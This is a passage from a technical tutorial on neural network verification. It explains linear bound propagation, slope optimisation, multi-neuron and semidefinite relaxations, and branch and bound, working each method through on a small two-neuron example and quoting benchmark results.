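When the loop ends, a single linear function of the input bounds the network's output from above. On a box, this function is largest at a corner, and the last line of the algorithm computes its value there, as interval arithmetic does for a single layer. If the region is a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the Euclidean length of g replaces the sum of absolute values.

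In the running example, both unstable neurons have l = -2 and u = 2, so s = 1/2 and the upper line is z/2 + 1:

```
output layer:    y = a1 + a2
upper lines:       ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1)
first layer:       = (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 2
                   = x1 + 2
worst corner:      ≤ 3
```

The bound of 3 equals the optimum of the triangle LP, but it took only two matrix products and one sum.

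In deeper networks, the algorithm finds l and u for each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes a further refinement in DeepPoly. At each layer on the way back to the input, DeepPoly also substitutes the known numerical bounds of that layer's neurons to get a candidate bound. It keeps the smallest of these candidates. In the example, substituting a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2 after the output layer gives 4, and continuing to the input gives 3.

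According to Kern and colleagues, under mild conditions back-substitution gives the same bound as an LP solver would if each neuron had exactly two lines, one above and one below. The triangle relaxation has two lower constraints, a ≥ z and a ≥ 0. Back-substitution replaces them with the weaker constraint a ≥ αz, a weighted average of the two, using a single α for each neuron.

The final step can also lose precision if the input region isn't a box. In *Fit-LRP*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) studied a spacecraft docking problem in which octagons limit the position and the velocity. To prove one of the speed limits, they had to show that a certain function was negative throughout this region. Its linear upper bound was 23.1 at the worst corner of the surrounding box. They divided the region into four convex pieces and maximised the same linear bound over each piece with an LP. The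 largest value was -0.82, which proved the property. These LPs take little compute because they contain only the four input variables and none of the network's neurons.

### Optimising the slopes

The slope α doesn't affect the upper bound in the running example, because both coefficients are positive and the algorithm uses only upper lines. It does affect the lower bound. With the lower line a ≥ αz and the same α for both neurons,

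y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2αx1 ≥ -2α.

The true minimum is 0, and the standard rules for choosing α give quite different results:

| Method | Rule for α | α in the example | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | u/(u - l) | 1/2 | -1 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ -l, otherwise 0 | 1 | -2 |
| α-CROWN | Optimised | 0 | 0 |

CROWN's rule minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. Here every α gives an area of 4, so the choice falls to the rule's tie-break, which happens to select the worst slope. The rule helps on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same slope as Wong and Kolter. When each pixel could change independently, the radius they could prove safe with CROWN's rule was 21% larger on a digit classifier and 26% larger on a CIFAR-10 network. The calculation took about twice as long.

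Since every α between 0 and 1 is valid, a program can search for the best one. Xu and colleagues introduced this method, which later became known as α-CROWN. It computes the gradient of the bound with respect to all the slopes, moves each slope a little in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the lower bound -2α has a gradient of -2. With a step size of 0.2, the search proceeds as follows:

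| Step | α | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | -1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | -0.4 |
| 3 | 0 (after resetting from -0.2) | 0 |

Each row is a proved bound, so the search can stop at any point. (In *Fast and Complete*, the formula for this search prints the minimum and maximum over α the wrong way round. The best lower bound is the maximum over α, and the best upper bound is the minimum.)

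Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes play the same role as the dual variables of the triangle LP. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes therefore give exactly the LP's optimum. But α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than an LP that uses the initial l and u, because the slopes in early layers also determine l and u in later ones. An LP solver has to treat l and u as constants, since making them variables would make the constraints nonlinear.

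A small extension of the running example shows the effect. Suppose a further layer computes

w = ReLU(y - 1) - y/2,

whose true maximum is 0.

1. With α = 1, the bounds on y are -2 and 3, so the new ReLU has l = -3 and u = 2. Its upper line is 0.4(y + 2), which gives w ≤ 0.8 - 0.1y. Inserting y ≥ -2 gives w ≤ 1.
2. An LP with the same l and u also includes the constraints a1 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0. Its bound is 0.8.
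3. With α = 0, the bounds on y are 0 and 3, so l rises to -1. The upper line becomes 2y/3, which gives w ≤ y/6 ≤ 0.5.

Running a new LP with the improved l and u would again give 0.5. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a larger network. The first LP gave much tighter bounds than back-substitution with a simple rule for the slopes, but optimising the slopes soon gave tighter bounds than that LP. A second LP, built with the optimised l and u, improved the bounds only slightly. They report that optimising the slopes on a GPU can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving an LP.

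The method also works for other activation functions, given a formula for valid lines with adjustable slopes. For one set of activations, Kern and colleagues counted 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN, compared with 154 for their own general rule, described in the previous section.

Optimised slopes don't prove the original claim that y is at most 2.5. In the running example, l and u are already exact and the triangle LP has an optimum of 3, so no choice of multipliers can give a bound below 3. Lowering the bound requires a tighter relaxation or splitting the problem into cases.

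### Cost in depth and width

Bounding one output takes about as much work as one backward pass. For a fully connected network with n layers of N neurons, that is roughly nN² multiplications. The algorithm repeats the pass for each of the nN neurons to find l and u, so the total is on the order of n²N³, as Zhang and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both state. Doubling the depth makes the calculation about four times as long, and doubling the width about eight times. For an ACAS Xu network, the total is a few million multiplications. CROWN needed about a minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

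Wong and Kolter's version saves some of this work by running separate passes only for unstable neurons. But it also needs one pass for each input dimension, which they considered "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, a dataset of full-sized photographs.

Back-substitution suits GPUs, which are fast at applying the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. All the neurons in a layer need the same sequence of steps, and each can be processed independently, so we can stack their coefficients as the rows of a matrix G and carry them back through a layer with the single product GW. The sign rule between products treats each entry separately, so it also runs in parallel. Slope optimisation repeats these operations, and ordinary deep-learning software computes its gradients.

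Memory is often the tighter limit. If two layers have 65,536 neurons each, the full matrix of coefficients between them has about 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. Müller and colleagues report that implementations based on standard matrix routines ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons.

Their verifier, GPUPoly, uses the fact that most of these coefficients are zero in image networks. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer. A neuron might depend on a 3 × 3 window one layer back and, if that layer's filter is 2 × 2, on a 4 × 4 window two layers back. GPUPoly computes these windows in advance and stores only the coefficients inside them, packed into small dense matrices that a GPU can multiply efficiently. It also skips steps that can't improve a bound. With these savings, it proved robustness for a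 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. Larger networks may need several accelerators, which a later section discusses.

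## Tighter relaxations: several neurons at once, and semidefinite programs

The triangle LP gives an upper bound of 3 for the running example, and no choice of slopes in linear bound propagation improves on it. The methods in this section track how neurons depend on each other or on shared inputs, which brings the bound below the 2.5 needed for a proof.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved that a method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region can't give a better bound than the triangle LP, provided that LPs of the same kind also supply l and u for every neuron. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

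This is because every other convex region containing a ReLU's graph also contains the triangle, and a larger region in one layer loosens the bounds l and u in the next.

Duality doesn't get past the barrier either, even if we attach multipliers to the original equations a = max(z, 0) without relaxing them first. Each neuron then contributes a separate term, a linear function of z and a that we must maximise over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The convex hull of the graph is the triangle, so the bound is the same as before.

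To measure how much the barrier limits verification in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best bound it allows. They solved to optimality two LPs for every hidden neuron and one for every wrong class, which took the 22 years of processor time mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of handwritten-digit test images that each method found misclassified or could not prove robust. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

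| Training | ε | True share (exact solver) | Best triangle LP | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The exact solver was limited to an hour per image, and the ranges come from images on which it ran out of time. In the first row, at most 5.78% of the images are vulnerable, but the best possible triangle LP fails to verify 10.04%. The LP's figure is close to the true one only for the network trained on an LP-based bound.

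A second experiment, on ten images per dataset, compared the largest radius that the LP proved safe with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. For digit classifiers trained normally or against attacks, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the LP's, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times the LP's. Part of this gap may come from the attack, which doesn't always find the closest adversarial example.

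The theorem covers only methods that treat each ReLU as a function of its own z between l and u, and that compute l and u from earlier layers. Ehlers' trick of assuming a violation, which proved the running example earlier, does not meet the second condition. The theorem also does not cover exact solvers or bounds based on Lipschitz constants, such as the product of norms, which reached 2.83 on the example. Salman and colleagues themselves pointed to semidefinite relaxations and to relaxing a ReLU together with the affine layer before it. Most later work on tighter relaxations has used one of these approaches or relaxed several neurons jointly.

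### A joint inequality for two neurons

In the running example, the two neurons together satisfy

a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2.

To derive this, consider which pairs (z1, z2) can occur. The map from (x1, x2) to (z1, z2) is affine, so it sends the input square to a convex region whose corners come from the corners of the square:

| Input (x1, x2) | (z1, z2) | a1 + a2 | 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
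| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, -1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (-1, 1) | (0, -2) | 0 | 0 |
| (-1, -1) | (-2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The region is a diamond, and the two sides of the inequality are equal at all four corners. Every other point of the diamond is a weighted average of the corners. The left-hand side is a convex function of (z1, z2), so its value there is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. The right-hand side is affine, so its value is exactly that average. The inequality therefore holds on the whole diamond. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, it gives

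y = a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2,

which is the true maximum.

The triangles don't imply this inequality. At z1 = z2 = 0 they allow a1 = a2 = 1, with a sum of 2, while the joint inequality limits the sum to 1. The triangles depend only on the bounds of -2 and 2 on z1 and z2, which describe a square twice the area of the diamond. The square includes the point (2, 2), which no input produces. Relaxing the neurons jointly improves on the triangles only because the network can't reach the whole square. Salman and colleagues prove that over a box, the convex hull of a whole ReLU layer is the combination of the individual triangles.

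For a network with one hidden layer, the convex hull of all the points (x, a) gives the exact maximum, because the output is a linear function of a. But verification is NP-hard even for these networks, so no method can find and use this hull quickly for every wide layer, and practical methods use only part of it.

### One neuron with several inputs

The triangle relaxation constrains a neuron's output using only z, not the inputs that produced z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the convex hull of a = ReLU(w·x + b) when x, the vector entering the layer, ranges over a box. This relaxation still handles one neuron at a time, but it gets past the barrier because it uses all the neuron's inputs.

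For the two neurons of the running example, the new upper limits are:

```
a1 ≤ 1 + x1      a1 ≤ 1 + x2
a2 ≤ 1 + x1      a2 ≤ 1 - x2
```

The inequality a1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds because 1 + x2 is never negative and x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. The upper side of the first neuron's triangle, a1 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, is the average of the two limits in the first row, so it is weaker than those two limits together. Adding a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 - x2 gives y ≤ 2, although each of these inequalities involves only one neuron.

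In general, let pi be the end of input i's interval that makes z smaller, and qi the end that makes it larger. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at pi and all the others are at qi. Suppose that ℓ(I) ≥ 0, but that z becomes negative if one further input h also moves to ph. Then

a ≤ (sum over i in I of wi(xi - pi)) + ℓ(I)(xh - ph)/(qh - ph).

Each valid choice of I and h gives one such inequality. Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the box, these inequalities describe the hull exactly. A neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" of them, or about 5 × 10^30 for 100 inputs.

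An LP solver doesn't need the whole list. It can start with the triangles, find the optimum, and add only inequalities that this optimum violates. Finding the most violated one for a neuron is quick:

1. For each input, compute the fraction (xi - pi)/(qi - pi), which shows how far it is from pi.
2. Move inputs into I in increasing order of this fraction, for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
3. The first input that would make it negative is h.

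Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a linear-time method for finding the inequality. In the running example, the triangle LP has an optimum at x = (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = 1.5. For the first neuron, the fractions are 1 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, so x2 enters I and x1 becomes h. The formula gives a1 ≤ 1 + x2, which limits a1 to 1 at this point and so rules out 1.5. The second neuron yields a2 ≤ 1 - x2 in the same way, and the LP with both inequalities added has an optimal value of 2. Inequalities added like this are called cutting planes, and a later section describes their use inside a search over cases.

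They also built a faster version without an LP solver. It runs back-substitution, checks each neuron for a violated inequality, replaces that neuron's upper line and runs again. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust on three digit classifiers, with average times per image:

| Method | 6 layers of 100 neurons | 9 layers of 200 neurons | Large convolutional network |
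|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| DeepPoly with new inequalities | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| Triangle LP with new inequalities | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) |
| Images that attacks failed to break | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On six of the seven networks tested, the version without a solver proved more images robust than the triangle LP, so one well-chosen line per neuron can prove more than a full triangle. But on the first network, even the best method could not prove robustness for about half of the images that survived the attacks.

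### Relaxing groups of neurons

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes multi-neuron relaxations as computing the convex hull of the joint inputs and outputs of several neurons in a layer. Two well-known verifiers that use them are kPoly (2019) and PRIMA (2022).

For a group of k neurons, the verifier first encloses the values of z that can occur together, for example by bounding sums and differences of the z values as well as each z alone. In the running example, z1 + z2 = 2x1 and z1 - z2 = 2x2 both lie between -2 and 2, and these four limits describe the diamond exactly. The verifier then cuts the enclosed region into up to 2^k pieces according to which neurons are on. Each ReLU is affine on each piece, so the verifier finally finds inequalities that enclose all the pieces at once and adds them to the LP. PRIMA approximates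 the hull of the pieces, because computing it exactly becomes very slow as groups grow.

The number of possible groups is also a problem, since a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. kPoly proved more images robust than the LP with the new single-neuron inequalities on two of the seven networks above, and fewer on the other five. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that the two ideas could be combined, since their inequalities do not capture the links between neurons in the same layer.

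Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, propose applying multi-neuron relaxation to only a few neurons. Their method scores each unstable neuron by how strongly fixing it on or off would affect the output bounds. It then picks the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score, and uses ordinary linear bounds for all other neurons.

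For the chosen neurons, it fixes the slopes of the joint inequalities in advance and computes only the constants. One of its templates for two neurons, with the slope of 1/2 that the running example's upper lines have, is

a1 + a2 - (z1 + z2)/2 ≤ d.

To find d, the method bounds the left-hand side separately for each on/off combination and keeps the largest result:

| Neurons that are on | Left-hand side | Largest value |
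|---|---|---|
| Both | (z1 + z2)/2 = x1 | 1 |
| First only | (z1 - z2)/2 = x2 | 1 |
| Second only | (z2 - z1)/2 = -x2 | 1 |
| Neither | -(z1 + z2)/2 = -x1 | 1 |

So d = 1, which gives the joint inequality derived above. The templates combine the chosen neurons with coefficients of -1, 0 or 1. This gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

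The method was added to the Marabou verifier, where it computes the initial bounds before any splitting. With a time limit of 235 minutes per query, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers with partial relaxation, 202 with DeepPoly bounds alone, and 94 with joint inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons. The figure of 94 comes from the study's own implementation of full multi-neuron relaxation, not from PRIMA. Full relaxation did better than partial relaxation on a network with multiplications and a softmax, solving all 36 queries compared with 29.

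### What relaxations can and cannot bound exactly

Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the network's exact minimum and maximum on every box within the domain. They ask which piecewise linear functions have at least one ReLU network for which a relaxation is precise. For any other piecewise linear function, the relaxation is too weak to give exact bounds on every box, whichever ReLU network computes the function.

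For functions of a single input, the relaxation determines which ones can be analysed precisely. Interval arithmetic can be precise for every monotone function, but not for some convex ones, such as the absolute value. The triangle relaxation and DeepPoly can be precise for all monotone and all convex functions, and Baader and colleagues leave open whether this extends to other functions. Multi-neuron relaxations can be precise for every piecewise linear function of one input, using a network with a single hidden layer.

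The triangle relaxation already fails with two inputs, because no finite ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2) has exact triangle bounds on every box. Yet this function is easy to bound by hand. It never decreases when an input grows, so its maximum on a box is at the upper corner.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through one such network, x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The ReLU's input, z = x1 - x2, lies between -1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU's output to be as large as (x1 - x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 on the network's output. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), but the network's true maximum is 1. Grouping unstable neurons, as kPoly does, can't help because only one neuron is unstable. The inequality ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ 1 - x2,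 which involves the inputs, lowers the bound to exactly 1. The formula of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues produces the same inequality.

Joint relaxations have limits of their own, which appear once there is a second hidden layer. Mao and colleagues consider the strongest relaxation that works layer by layer, which takes the exact convex hull of every layer however wide it is. Their example starts from the same input square as the running example:

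```
u1 = ReLU(-x1 - 1.5x2 - 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(-x1 + 1.5x2 - 0.5)
output = |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|
```

The output layer's absolute values can be built from more ReLUs. The first layer produces (2, 0) from the input (-1, -1) and (0, 2) from (-1, 1), but no input produces their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0, and constraints on later layers can't remove that point. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, while the true minimum of the output is 1. Multiplying the output weights by any k > 0 makes the error at least k, so the error has no upper limit.

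Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not eliminate this error for all networks. Even if a method takes exact hulls of any 90% of a network's layers at once, one can insert layers that pass u1 and u2 on unchanged until no single group spans both halves of the example, and the same error occurs. Mao and colleagues prove this for every fraction below 100%, extend the result to sigmoid and tanh activations, and give proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean.

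They also show that one can rewrite any network so that the layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact on a given region. The rewriting adds a step that clips the output to its true range, so one has to know that range first. Clipping also works for interval arithmetic, although they present the result as something single-neuron relaxations can't achieve. In the running example, 2 - ReLU(2 - y) equals y everywhere on the square. Interval arithmetic puts y in [0, 4], so 2 - y lies in [-2, 2] and its ReLU in [0, 2], giving the exact output range [0, 2]. Multi-neuron relaxations do have an advantage under Baader and colleagues' stricter test, which requires exact bounds on every box. For max(x1, x2), the triangle relaxation can't pass this test, but the hull over the inputs can.

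### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from a different description of the ReLU. The equation a = max(z, 0) is equivalent to three conditions:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a - z) = 0.

The equation forces a to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. Input limits can also be written as quadratic constraints, since l ≤ x ≤ u is equivalent to (x - l)(x - u) ≤ 0. For inputs between -1 and 1, this becomes x² ≤ 1.

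The next step, called lifting, treats every product of two variables as a new variable. In the running example, let v = (1, x1, x2, a1, a2), and let P be the 5 × 5 matrix whose entries are all the products of two entries of v. The quadratic conditions are linear in the entries of P. For example, a1(a1 - z1) = 0 means that the entry for a1² equals the sum of the entries for x1a1 and x2a1.

A matrix P comes from a single vector v in this way if it has rank one, is positive semidefinite and has a 1 in its top-left corner. Positive semidefinite means that P is symmetric and w·Pw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, but rank-one matrices don't, so the relaxation drops the rank-one condition. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), which maximises a linear function of a positive semidefinite matrix under linear constraints. Its feasible set contains every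 true behaviour of the network, so its optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

We can solve the example by hand with a geometric fact that Raghunathan and colleagues use. The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are always the dot products of some vectors. The relaxation therefore replaces the number 1 by a unit vector e, and x1, x2, a1 and a2 by vectors as well, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2. The value of a variable is its vector's dot product with e. The constraints become:

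```
inputs:  |x1| ≤ 1,  |x2| ≤ 1
ReLUs:   a1·a1 = a1·z1,  a2·a2 = a2·z2
         ai·e ≥ 0  and  ai·e ≥ zi·e   for i = 1, 2
```

The equation for a1 means that a1 lies on a sphere with centre z1/2 and radius |z1|/2. The point of this sphere that reaches furthest in the direction of e gives a1·e ≤ (z1·e + |z1|)/2, and the same holds for a2. Adding the two:

```
a1·e + a2·e ≤ (z1 + z2)·e/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2
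            = x1·e + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

x1·e ≤ |x1| ≤ 1
|z1|² + |z2|² = 2|x1|² + 2|x2|² ≤ 4,   so   |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2√2

a1·e + a2·e ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41
```

This proves that y is at most 2.5. The proof uses a limit on |z1|² + |z2|², which the triangles lack. This limit links the two neurons, so |z1| and |z2| can each be 2, but not at the same time.

The bound is the exact optimum of the SDP. It is reached when x1 = e and x2 is a unit vector at right angles to e, which gives the following matrix, rounded to two decimals:

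```
        1      x1     x2     a1     a2
1       1      1      0      1.21   1.21
x1      1      1      0      1.21   1.21
x2      0      0      1      0.50  -0.50
a1      1.21   1.21   0.50   1.71   1.21
a2      1.21   1.21  -0.50   1.21   1.71
```

The entry for x2 is 0 while the entry for x2² is 1. No real number satisfies both, and the rank-one condition would have excluded this combination.

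Raghunathan and colleagues also compared the SDP with the triangle LP on one-hidden-layer networks with random sign weights and inputs between -1 and 1. With m neurons and d inputs, the LP's bound on the sum of the neurons is at least md/2, while the SDP's bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √d. They prove this by showing that, in this setting, the SDP bound is never worse than the product of norms from the previous section.

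On trained digit classifiers with ε = 0.1, the differences were large. The figures give the share of 1,000 test images on which an attack succeeded or a method could not prove robustness:

| Network | Attack | SDP | Triangle LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, trained on a bound on the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| 1 hidden layer, trained on Wong and Kolter's bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| 3 hidden layers, trained against attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

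In the second row, the SDP beats the LP even on a network trained to make an LP-based bound tight. The last row probably exaggerates the difference, because both methods took l and u from interval arithmetic, which is loose beyond the first layer. Like the LP, the SDP needs these intermediate bounds, and without them it failed on more than 90% of the images.

### Making semidefinite bounds cheaper

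The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the LP took about 5 minutes. The matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one extra, so the network in the table's last row, with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, needs 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that the running time of SDP verifiers grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. They consider these verifiers impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and accelerators.

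A verifier can reduce the computation by writing P as VVᵀ, where V has only a few columns, and optimising V. The optimal matrix in the running example has rank two, so V would need 10 entries instead of 25. The problem in V is no longer convex, and a feasible V doesn't prove an upper bound, so the verifier still needs dual multipliers. In Chiu and colleagues' tests, a low-rank verifier from 2023 called BM-Full proved a small digit classifier robust on 53% of images. Attacks showed that the classifier could be robust on at most 54%. BM-Full took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

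SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming only to derive a formula, then runs ordinary bound propagation with it. It is meant for inputs within a fixed Euclidean distance of an image, which form a ball. Bound propagation normally encloses this ball in a box before choosing its lines, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines but recalculates the constant term for the ball, which adds one parameter per layer to optimise.

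For a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes, and up to √n times smaller than the old one. In the running example, every (z1, z2) lies in the disc of radius 2 centred at the origin. Recalculating the constant for this disc tightens the back-substitution bound from y ≤ x1 + 2 to y ≤ x1 + √2. On the square, this gives a maximum of 1 + √2, which equals the SDP's bound but needs no SDP solver.

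The largest network in Chiu and colleagues' tests was a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters:

| Method | Images proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN, which also splits cases | 5% | 289 s |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Upper limit from attacks | 72.5% | - |

Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which helps explain why the product of norms does so well here. The results could be quite different on networks without this training. SDP-CROWN isn't always the best of the scalable methods. On the small digit classifier, it proved 32.5% of the images robust in 2.5 seconds each, while a verifier that combines case splitting with cutting planes proved 41% in 173 seconds.

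### All the bounds on the running example

| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | No |
| Zonotope | 3 | No |
| Triangle LP | 3 | No |
| Linear bound propagation, any slopes | 3 | No |
| Product of layer norms | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | No |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | Yes |
| Bound propagation with SDP-CROWN's constant | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | Yes |
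| One neuron with several inputs | 2 | Yes |
| Joint inequality for two neurons | 2 | Yes |
| Exact solution (MILP) | 2 | Yes |

Whether the triangle or the SDP is tighter depends on the network. For a single ReLU, the triangle is at least as tight as the SDP, and often tighter. If z lies between -1 and 3, the triangle limits a to at most 0.75 at z = 0, while the SDP allows √3/2, or about 0.87. The SDP is tighter in the running example because it links the two neurons, and because their bounds of -2 and 2 are symmetric, which is the case where the SDP is as tight as the triangle on each neuron alone.

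## Branch and bound: turning loose bounds into complete proofs

When a relaxation's bound is too loose to settle a property, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. This is branch and bound, which Land and Doig introduced in 1960 for problems with whole-number variables. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) fits seemingly different verifiers into this one scheme. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) develops the scheme further and shows that Reluplex and Ehlers' solver are special cases of it.

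### The algorithm

To prove that c·y ≤ d for every input in X, the verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem.

1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on c·y.
2. If the bound is at most d, the property holds in this case. Go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the case, such as the one where the relaxation reached its maximum. If c·y exceeds d there, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
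4. Otherwise, split the case into two smaller ones that together cover it, and add both to the list.
5. If the list is empty, the property holds on all of X. If not, return to step 1.

The cases form a tree with the original problem at its root. The order in which the verifier takes cases from the list matters most when the property is false, because a good order leads to a counterexample early. Bunel and colleagues always take the case with the worst bound.

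In the running example, the triangle relaxation gives 3 at the root, so the verifier splits on the sign of z1. If z1 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0 and only the second neuron's triangle remains:

y ≤ (z2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2.

If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 = z1 and

y ≤ z1 + (z2 + 2)/2 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The relaxation reaches this 3 at (1, 1), but the network outputs 2 there, so the verifier has no counterexample and splits this case on the sign of z2. The output is x1 + x2 when z2 ≤ 0 and 2x1 when z2 ≥ 0, and both are at most 2.

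```
whole square: 3
|-- z1 ≤ 0: 2, proved
|-- z1 ≥ 0: 3
    |-- z2 ≤ 0: 2, proved
    |-- z2 ≥ 0: 2, proved
```

The proof uses three leaves, although the square has four affine pieces, because the bound for z1 ≤ 0 was good enough without a second split.

### Why the search ends

Suppose k neurons are unstable at the root. Each split fixes one of them as on or off. The root's bounds remain valid in every smaller case, so no stable neuron becomes unstable. A path therefore contains at most k splits, and the tree has at most 2^k leaves.

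It remains to show that the verifier can settle a case in which every neuron is fixed. All the network's equations are then linear, so an LP that includes the split conditions describes the case exactly. If the LP has no solution, the case contains no inputs. If its optimum is at most d, the property holds there. If its optimum exceeds d, the solution contains a real input on which the network produces that value, which is a counterexample. (An input with z = 0 belongs to both sides of a split, but both give a = 0.)

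The proof that branch and bound finishes depends on each ReLU having two linear pieces. It does not cover sigmoid networks, because splitting a sigmoid leaves two curved pieces that each still need a relaxation. Branch and bound can still improve the bounds for these networks.

### Splitting the input box or the neurons

The verifier can also divide the input region. In the running example, cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives bounds of 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0 gives two unit squares, each with a bound of exactly 2.5, so the verifier proves the property with three boxes. If it cuts at x2 = 0 first, both halves have a bound of 8/3 and it needs four boxes.

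Input splits tighten the bounds of neurons in every layer, while a neuron split may do little for the layers before it. Input splits also never create an empty case, whereas a combination of neuron splits may be one that no input satisfies.

But input splitting may not finish when a property holds with no slack. Suppose the limit in the example were 2. The tree of neuron splits above would still prove the property, since all its leaves have a bound of 2. With input splits, some box always contains the corner (1, 1). If that box has sides of length h, its triangle bound is 2 + h/2, which stays above 2 however small the box becomes.

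Input splitting also becomes impractical in high dimensions. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would give 2^784 boxes, and halving the range of a single pixel hardly changes the output bounds. A neuron split instead divides the region according to a combination of many pixels. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which bounds each case with joint inequalities, considers only neuron splits for this reason.

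Cutting the box can work very well when there are few inputs. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, Bunel and colleagues' best method split inputs and solved 98.40% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which used a potentially faster LP solver. Most of the improvement seems to come from changes other than splitting inputs, since a simple version that split neurons did almost as well as one that split inputs. One of these changes was to recompute l and u in every case. This made each case slower (1.81 seconds, against 0.30 for Reluplex) but left far fewer cases to check.

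Among current tools, NeuralSAT and PyRAT split inputs when a network has few of them and neurons otherwise, while CORA splits both at once, according to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer in *NeuralSAT* and to Ladner and colleagues.

Two further variations handle problems that don't fit this choice well:

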